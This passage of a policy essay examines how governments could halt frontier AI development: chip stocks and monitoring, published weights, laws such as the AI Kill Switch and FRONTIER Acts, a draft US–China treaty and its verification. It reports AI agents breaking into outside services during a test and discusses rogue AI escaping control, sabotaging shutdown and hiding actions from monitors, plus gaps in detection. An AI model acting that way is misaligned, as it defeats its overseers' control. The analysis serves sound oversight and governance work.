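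The percentages also understate the remaining problem. When 90% of chips have controls, the other 10% will be all the chips that existed when controls were introduced. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year until the beginning of 2029, those older chips will amount to roughly 340–400 million H100-equivalents, and a training run the size of Grok 4's needs only about 160,000. Regulators would have to find and inspect the old chips, buy them up or wait years for them to fail.

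Putting controls in new chips also conflicts with the chip embargo. If governments stop all production of AI chips, no new ones with controls will be made, and the existing stock will remain as hard to govern as it was on the day of the embargo. To use both measures, governments would have to get the controls into chips well before the emergency, or allow production of chips with controls to continue.

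### Chips and models that a shutdown would miss

Power lines and heat would probably reveal a secret data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips. An owner could put it inside a mountain and run it on diesel, but *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that 10,000 advanced chips would need about one tanker of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need 20.

Public lists are still incomplete. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database are in China, and Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources. Intelligence agencies surely know of more sites. Chip makers have sales records, but a record that a country bought a million chips doesn't show which building each one is in.

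Small clusters are harder to find. A thousand chips use about as much power as a thousand American homes, so they could sit in an ordinary warehouse. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about nine and a half months. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third, the same chips could train an equally capable model in just over three months. A halt could therefore still work for a year or two with small clusters hidden, but the longer it lasted, the more of them inspectors would have to find, unless the halt also slowed research into better methods.

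A developer could also combine many small sites. Data Center Richness describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a fairly small model on computers spread over three continents, using methods that let distant chips exchange results less often. Such training is still less convenient than using one big site, and nobody is known to have made a frontier model this way over the open internet. But a rule covering only large data centres would give companies a reason to split their work across smaller ones. Regulators would need to add up all the chips each developer uses, wherever they are.

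Published model weights are the most serious gap, because anyone with a copy can keep using it, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, and one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has more than two terabytes of memory. Thousands of organisations own such a server. People can also give published models new abilities through post-training, which can cost much less than training a model from scratch.

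A stop can therefore prevent the next model from being built, but it can't recall models whose weights are already published. The best open models are some months behind the frontier, so AI at roughly that level would remain available after a stop. Barnett and colleagues list two technical remedies, both of which they rate as low in readiness: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that resist further training. Refusing to publish dangerous models needs no new technology, but it has to happen before the emergency. Companies must also prevent theft, because stolen weights are as hard to recover as published ones.

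### An AI system that has spread beyond its operator's machines

*AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got into at least four outside services during the Hugging Face incident. But the model was still running on OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could stop it by shutting down its own systems. It would be much worse if a model copied its weights to other people's computers and kept running there.

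In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the US could do if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. He limits himself to methods that might work globally, at short notice and without other countries' help, which leaves very drastic ones.

The most destructive option for disabling the chips is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the mainland US with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A data centre's walls might still protect its chips, while the power grid would probably suffer serious damage. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that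 this is viable.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and to coordinate its copies, but would not remove it. Nobody controls the whole network, which has more than a thousand exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. The US might be able to partly disrupt the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, because American organisations run most of its central servers. But stored copies of the addresses would keep many names working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would also cut connections needed by hospitals, banks, emergency services and the people trying to fix the problem.

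Vermeer also considers releasing other AI programs against the rogue system. Some would spread to the same computers and use up their processing power, and others would find the rogue system and delete it. He thinks these are relatively more likely to work, and the programs sent to delete it could use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. But neither kind of program exists yet, and one with enough freedom to defeat the rogue system might itself escape control.

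Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably offer no reliable answer once an AI has spread globally, so prevention matters most. His paper is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures and cooperation between countries. Where the authorities know which computers the system is using, he says, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. But it is difficult to know which computers those are. In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, working out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

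Governments could make a runaway system easier to contain by preparing for it. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, financial services and online job sites check their customers' identities, which would make it harder for an AI to earn money and rent computers. They also recommend fixing security flaws widely and giving power grids and stock markets their own safety cut-offs. Vermeer wants countries to agree on their responses before a crisis, so that each can act quickly on the machines within its reach.

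## Do governments have the legal power to order a stop?

No US law clearly lets an official order an American company to stop training a model on its own chips in the United States. The government can block foreign access to a model within hours, and a president could try to stretch older emergency laws to cover training, but the courts might reject that. Several proposals would create this power, and one bill, the FRONTIER Act, explicitly covers development. The European Union's powers mostly begin when a model goes on the market. Britain has an emergency law broad enough to ban training, and the Chinese government can stop a company without much regard for the law.

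### Export controls

The Fable 5 order is the best guide to what export law can do. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for something it could do before without one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the requirement covered any export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country of the models. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick ended the restriction with another letter.

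Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies, usually about particular Chinese customers. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, lawyers called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national and models that had faced no export controls before. They thought its most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows letters about activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Reuters then obtained the letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reported that the letter's stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

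Both grounds depend on foreigners obtaining something, so export law is badly suited to a model that is dangerous in American hands. It could still disrupt training. Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country counts as an export. If a letter covered the code and methods behind a model in training, the developer would have to get licences for its foreign researchers or take them off the project. Either would hurt any leading AI company, but its American staff could continue the work.

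A company would find such a letter hard to challenge in court. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the law under which courts usually review agency decisions, so the company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded the act or violated the Constitution. It could argue that the letter violates its right to free speech, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but it is unclear whether model weights also count as speech.

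Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of how fast courts move. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, and Anthropic won a preliminary victory in a California court on 26 March (Faegre Drinker, *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*). In September a different court upheld a parallel label under another law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). An order with a weak legal basis might therefore last only a few weeks, unless the government could support it with a second law.

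### Emergency economic powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of other business and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It applies to any company in the United States, and a president could issue an order in a day. Officials used it to stop production in 1951, when they banned the manufacture of colour televisions for general sale to save materials during the Korean War.

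A president could argue along the same lines that the armed forces needed the country's AI chips, and assign data centres to defence work instead of training. But Congress has since narrowed the act. To control a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs otherwise. AI chips are scarce, but a judge might see that the order's real purpose was to leave them idle.

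The act is more reliable for getting information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for federal reviews of new frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary, according to Mollenkamp.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is just as fast. The president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and can then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This could stop an American cloud company from renting chips to a foreign developer, or freeze a foreign investor's stake in an AI company. The government would struggle to justify using it against an American company training a model for itself, unless it could tie the danger to a foreign country.

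Courts have repeatedly rejected broad uses of the 1977 act. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, partly because the act exempts "informational materials". In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, about a year after Trump began using it to impose them. Courts can act much faster when a president shuts or seizes businesses at home. In April 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike. A judge ruled against him within three weeks, and the Supreme Court agreed in June.

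A legally doubtful order may be enough for an emergency stop if it holds for a few weeks. On 6 March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under a First World War law that probably didn't allow it. The banks obeyed, and Congress approved the closure three days later. An order to stop AI development could work the same way after a frightening accident, if the companies were frightened too and Congress had a bill ready to pass.

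### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, published by Lieu's office, argued that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down a system that escapes human control.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some AI companies to keep the ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. It would cover a company that offers an AI system to others through a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year, if developing the system took compute that would cost more than $100 million to rent. The Department of Homeland Security would set the detailed rules within 90 days and could also require milder options, such as slowing the system down or moving users to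 an earlier version.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these measures after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. That means one of the following, outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
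- It hides an ability, intention or action from the people or software monitoring it.
- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal nobody gave it or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Five days without a reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Even the maximum for defiance, about $600 million a month, is unlikely to deter the richest developers.

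The bill would do little to help stop development. Its list of required abilities doesn't cover training, and an order can only follow an incident, although hiding something from a monitor would count as one. The exemption for structured testing also leaves a large gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, mostly using an internal model that the company never meant to release. Homeland Security could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the law didn't apply because it had never offered the model to customers.

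The bill had attracted several more sponsors from both parties by 5 October but had not come to a vote, according to PolicyRisk.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a much stronger bill on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

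An emergency order would work like this:

1. The largest developers must hire a licensed outside evaluator. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to alert the secretary, who can also act without an alert.
2. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. Normally the company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this if there is no time.
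3. The order takes effect when the company receives it. It also covers modified versions of the model and most later models trained on its outputs.
4. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide.
5. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. To continue the stop, the secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable only on a new finding.

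Courts could not intervene before a final order, except on constitutional claims. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

This power comes closest to a legal circuit breaker, but it applies to one developer at a time. To stop the whole industry, the secretary would need a separate finding about each company's model, including models that had shown no sign of danger. AI R&D automation is not among the listed dangers, so the secretary would have to link it to a particular kind of disaster. The bill also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which a site with 100,000 advanced chips would take about a month to reach. It is unclear whether the secretary could stop a training run before it passes that threshold.

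The bill would also take powers away, because it would become the only legal means for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could no longer improvise with the Defense Production Act on those grounds. This trade is reasonable if the new power works, but bad if the secretary refuses to use it.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. Semafor reported that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was a separate Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting. Cruz said it would cover catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which sounds narrower than the House bill.

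### What Anthropic proposed, and what Amodei proposed six weeks later

In its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asked for governments to have the legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill's thresholds for harm resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but its procedure is very different. The Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only after persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The first suspension would last 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

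Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win in court before a company had to stop, whereas the FRONTIER Act makes the company stop first and contest the order afterwards. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft never tells the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. No other agency or official could suspend a model, and state legislatures and courts could not do so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

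Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, since the government had twice taken action against it that year on disputed grounds. A judge can also issue a temporary order within a day or two when the facts are simple, but here the facts would be technical, and the company would know far more about them than the government.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but is not satisfied by it, and thinks a company that circulates a draft is showing Congress what it would settle for.

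Amodei's outline of 30 November goes well beyond the draft. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that it would give an agency the power to block a training run and would write into law the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one. A fixed wait would slow development rather than stop it, but it has a great advantage over the emergency orders in the other proposals, because it would apply to every new model and nobody would have to prove that a particular one was dangerous.

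The outline also differs from the October draft on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project objects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a law slowing only American companies can't buy enough time, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

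### State laws

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets an official stop AI development, but both might help someone else decide to stop it by bringing incidents to light sooner. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so the law covers some unreleased models. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

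California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models prepare a way to turn them off, which Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024) called "effectively a kill switch". The shutdown had to cover training, which most later proposals leave out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in 2026 he ordered a study of a frontier AI kill switch, due on 16 November.

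A Texas law lets the grid operator cut off large new data centres, but only when the state is short of electricity. State courts can also use ordinary law to order a company to stop a dangerous activity, if someone sues and shows that serious harm is imminent. The FRONTIER Act would override the frontier-safety rules in California, New York and Illinois but leave generally applicable laws in place.

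### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself, including by examining the source code. It can then require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where it considers this "necessary and appropriate". If the developer ignores the demand, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large technology company, 3% is several billion euros.

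That test is much looser than the American proposals' requirement of an imminent catastrophe. But the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it mostly doesn't cover purely internal use. The Commission might therefore learn that a company is training a very large model and have no power to stop it. It also has no fast emergency procedure for these models. It would normally collect evidence and hold talks with the developer first, which could easily take months. A withdrawal would apply only in Europe, so an American company could obey and carry on training at home.

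### Britain and China

Britain has relied on voluntary cooperation with AI companies. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release with the developers' consent, but it cannot order developers to stop. In 2024 the government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it repeatedly delayed them.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers much broader and less targeted powers. They can make regulations that prohibit specified activities or take over property if an emergency is under way or about to happen and threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as loss of life or disruption to supplies of money, energy or communications. Ministers must believe that the regulations are urgent and proportionate and that existing law is not enough. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones.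 These powers could plausibly cover a training run in a British data centre, or Google DeepMind's research in London, but not the American data centres where most frontier training happens. No government has used the powers, so nobody knows how strictly a court would read the conditions.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a service it offers to the public. The rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so on paper China has the same gap as Europe.

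In practice the Chinese government has other ways to stop a company. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In September 2025 they told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. An instruction to stop training would probably work as fast, and no Chinese AI company would expect to defeat it in court. It is less clear whether officials would want to give that instruction.

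China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, recommends circuit breakers and ways for people to take control of a system immediately in extreme situations. These measures act on a system that is already running and would not stop a company from training the next one. The framework is also guidance and has no penalties of its own.

### Which powers reach a model in training

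Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for products, so the rules apply best to models that customers already use. The table assumes the company obeys during any court case.

| Power | Legal test | Speed | Training | Release or use | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Risk from foreign access or use | Hours | Only by excluding foreign staff | Yes, where foreigners could get access | Exports only |
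| Defense Production Act | Needs of national defence | Days | Doubtful | Doubtful | Possibly, by allocating them |
| US emergency economic powers | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Days | Only with a foreign link | Only with a foreign link | Only with a foreign link |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Days | No | Yes, for commercial systems | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Takes effect on delivery | Yes, one developer at a time | Yes, including internal use | No |
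| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Depends on the court | Not clearly | Yes | No |
| Amodei's outline | None for the 60-to-90-day wait | Automatic | Yes | Delays use in AI research | No |
| California and New York laws | No power to stop | None | Reporting only | Reporting only | No |
| EU AI Act | "Necessary and appropriate" | Probably months | No | Yes, within the EU | No |
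| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Serious emergency, under way or about to happen | Hours to days | Yes, within the UK | Yes, within the UK | Yes, within the UK |
| Chinese government instructions | No clear test in practice | Hours to days | Yes | Yes | Yes |

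## Can rival countries stop together and check on each other?

A national law can't stop work in a rival's data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That is a rough guess, but it fits the gap of some months that still separated the best Chinese and American models in late 2026. The Chinese company would then take the lead, though it would probably slow down, because China has far fewer chips and the company would have no better American model to copy. If the US and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

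Two rivals could both prefer stopping together to racing, yet keep racing because each expects the other to cheat. A workable plan therefore has to let each government check for itself what the other is doing. The most detailed attempt is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, an institute that favours a halt.

### What the draft agreement would forbid

The draft aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI so much better than humans at thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The restrictions would last until governments thought it safe to continue, which could take decades. The main ones are limits on training compute:

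| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer hands over its code and data for review, uses only approved methods, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

This ceiling is very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much compute to train, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one above the ceiling without special permission, which would be for things like medicine or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better methods get more out of the same compute every year.

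Each country would also have to declare every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners. Smaller clusters would move into these data centres, and their owners would use the chips remotely. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had watched them being destroyed.

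An appendix to the draft gives a slower, more believable timetable. Inspectors would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they might need two years to find the smallest. This suggests that many countries would miss the treaty's own deadline.

The draft also restricts research, because a limit on compute alone would gradually stop working. If methods become three times as efficient each year, after four years a run at the ceiling would match one that now needs about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The restrictions cover research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in some organisations. The MIRI team estimates that the top AI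 companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

That is few enough to track, but this is still probably the weakest part of the plan. A few people with ordinary computers can work on a new idea unnoticed. AI agents now do some of the research too, and nobody can interview them about past jobs as they could a human researcher.

The US and China would run the agreement through an executive council on which each had a veto. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not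 to retaliate. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its chips.

Under the draft, either country can ask for a surprise inspection, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval has to be unanimous, so the US or China could veto an inspection of its own secret site. The other side could at least infer from a veto that something was probably wrong. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

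### How the plan could fail

Scher and colleagues say the main threats to the agreement are countries that never join and secret government projects in countries that do. A leader who suspected such a project might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence first. They also worry about a sudden advance in methods. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. Another advance like that could make small, unmonitored clusters dangerous with little warning.

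Delay is already undermining the MIRI team's proposed agreement. In November 2025 the team thought its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, partly because existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on training and mostly leave inference alone. The team warned that once models can do a substantial share of AI research, governments need to control inference as well, which requires much more intrusive checks. By August 2026 Anthropic's models were completing about a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, so the 2025 text would need a much stronger section on inference before anyone signed it.

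### Verification, step by step

Inspectors would begin with the records of the few factories that make AI chips and their memory, and the companies that sell them. They would then compare these with what each country had declared:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips declared

Some chips would always be unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China by 2025, while Epoch AI counted only 1.16 million H100-equivalents in China's known stock at the end of that year. Even if records covered 98% of the world's 50–60 million H100-equivalents, about a million would be missing.

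The next step is to look for the missing chips. Satellites can find those in big data centres. Inspectors might also have to visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses enough electricity to hide a data centre's consumption. The MIRI team thinks that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000, and thinks those of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

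Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. One method is to have the operator declare every job. Inspectors pick a few at random, rerun them on a computer they trust and compare the results. They also add up the declared jobs, and if these account for only 70% of the chips' working time, the operator has to explain the rest. Another method is to connect the chips with cables too slow for large pre-training runs. If none of this gives enough assurance, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm they stay off.

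Spies and whistleblowers can reveal what inspectors miss. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, chip dealers and researchers, any of whom might talk. The draft offers informants and their families asylum, and makes it a violation to punish them. This could work well if people on a secret project fear superintelligence themselves, but nobody can count on a whistleblower coming forward.

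| Method | What it can reveal | Does it work now? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Mostly, though smuggling leaves gaps |
| Satellites and electricity data | Clusters of about 10,000 chips or more | Yes |
| Visits by inspectors | Whether chips are present, and whether they are off | Yes, if the country lets them in |
| Slow cables between chips | Nothing, but they make large pre-training runs impractical | Yes, though less useful against reinforcement learning |
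| Running declared jobs again | Whether the operator described the work honestly | Needs development |
| Monitoring of inference | Whether AI systems are doing forbidden research | Needs development, and may never be reliable |
| Controls built into chips | Where chips are and what they do, without a visit | Two to five years of development, as of 2025 |
| Spies and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Yes, but unpredictably |

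Governments could check today that a known data centre is off, but they are much less able to check that a running one is doing only permitted work. Checking that data centres are off could be enough for a short emergency halt, but a halt lasting years would require checking what running data centres do, because people would want their AI services back.

Military data centres would be a particular problem. The draft allows less intrusive checks there to protect secrets, but these are the sites where each country would most expect the other to cheat.

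### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks a halt would need to reach a dangerous system. It has to be longer than the time the others need to notice, agree on a response and carry it out. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea, aiming to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

For a single training run, the calculation is:

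breakout time = compute of the dangerous run ÷ (hidden chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in use)

Suppose a violator has hidden 10,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and busy 40% of the time. Together they do 4 × 10^18 operations a second. Nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be, so this estimate uses the size of Grok 4's training run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the hidden chips about four years. They would pass the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within three days, but the ceiling is 500 times smaller than the Grok 4 run, which leaves a wide safety margin.

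Better methods shrink this margin quickly. After a year in which methods become three times as efficient, the same chips need 16 months. Stolen weights could save even more time, because the thief starts with a finished model and only has to train it further. The last column assumes that the further training takes a tenth of the original compute.

| Hidden chips | Methods as they are | After one year of better methods | After two years | With stolen weights |
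|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 years | 13 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 48 months | 16 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 5 months | 7 weeks | 16 days | 2 weeks |

These figures cover only the final training run. A violator that also had to experiment would take longer, perhaps much longer, since final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. But if the stolen model was already dangerous, the breakout time would be only the time needed to copy it.

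A country could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using the chips it had declared. China's known stock at the end of 2025 could in theory complete the example run in under two weeks. In practice nobody could link all those chips together, but a tenth of them could finish the run in about four months. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep today's AI services running. They note that if governments dismantled the chips and factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Another option in their commentary is for the US and China each to hold an off-switch for the other's data centres, but the necessary chip controls don't exist yet.

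### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later became Meta's AI chief. The idea borrows from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War belief that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

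Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power from superintelligence, or to lose control of it, has a strong reason to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly attack power plants or data centres. If every government expects this response, none gains much by trying to get ahead. They think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers to some extent, and that governments should make the threats clearer and more credible.

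Deterrence needs no treaty, and a government can start preparing for it alone. But the threat works only if each side can tell when the other is doing what the threat is meant to prevent. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised this objection in 2025, arguing that the number of chips a country has is a poor guide to what its AI can do, and that a breakthrough could come too suddenly for rivals to react. The share of AI research done by AI rises gradually, with no distinct event like a missile launch to detect. A government might therefore attack a harmless project, or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

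One reply is that deterrence has never needed perfect information. A country close to crossing a red line can't be sure that its rival will hold back, and that uncertainty may make it cautious. AI companies also have thousands of employees and imperfect security, so foreign spies probably learn a good deal. Governments can agree in advance on warning signs, such as an attempt to fully automate AI research, and allow some inspections to check for them.

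The reply about uncertainty is only partly convincing, because the same uncertainty that makes a cautious government hold back may lead a nervous one to strike early. Spies may not know enough, either. In 2026 OpenAI took about two months to understand what its own agents were doing on its own computers, and a foreign intelligence service would have had to do better from outside. There is also a serious risk that a nuclear-armed country would treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war.

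Inspections and agreed warning signs are a better answer, but they bring back much of the treaty that deterrence was supposed to replace. The MIRI draft combines a treaty with deterrence. It permits sabotage and military strikes, and it presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Those limits may be set at the wrong level, but inspectors could measure whether training exceeds them.

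### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US and China are talking about AI, but neither has publicly offered to stop frontier development. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and another round of talks by November. The two official statements are nearly identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

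A channel like this would be very useful in an emergency, because a government about to shut down its data centres would want to tell its rival why. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has explained which incidents it would report or how much it would disclose. MIRI's *Summary* of its plan puts such channels in the second of several stages, along with advance notice of large training runs. In the next stage, the two countries would negotiate limits on training and jointly test verification methods.

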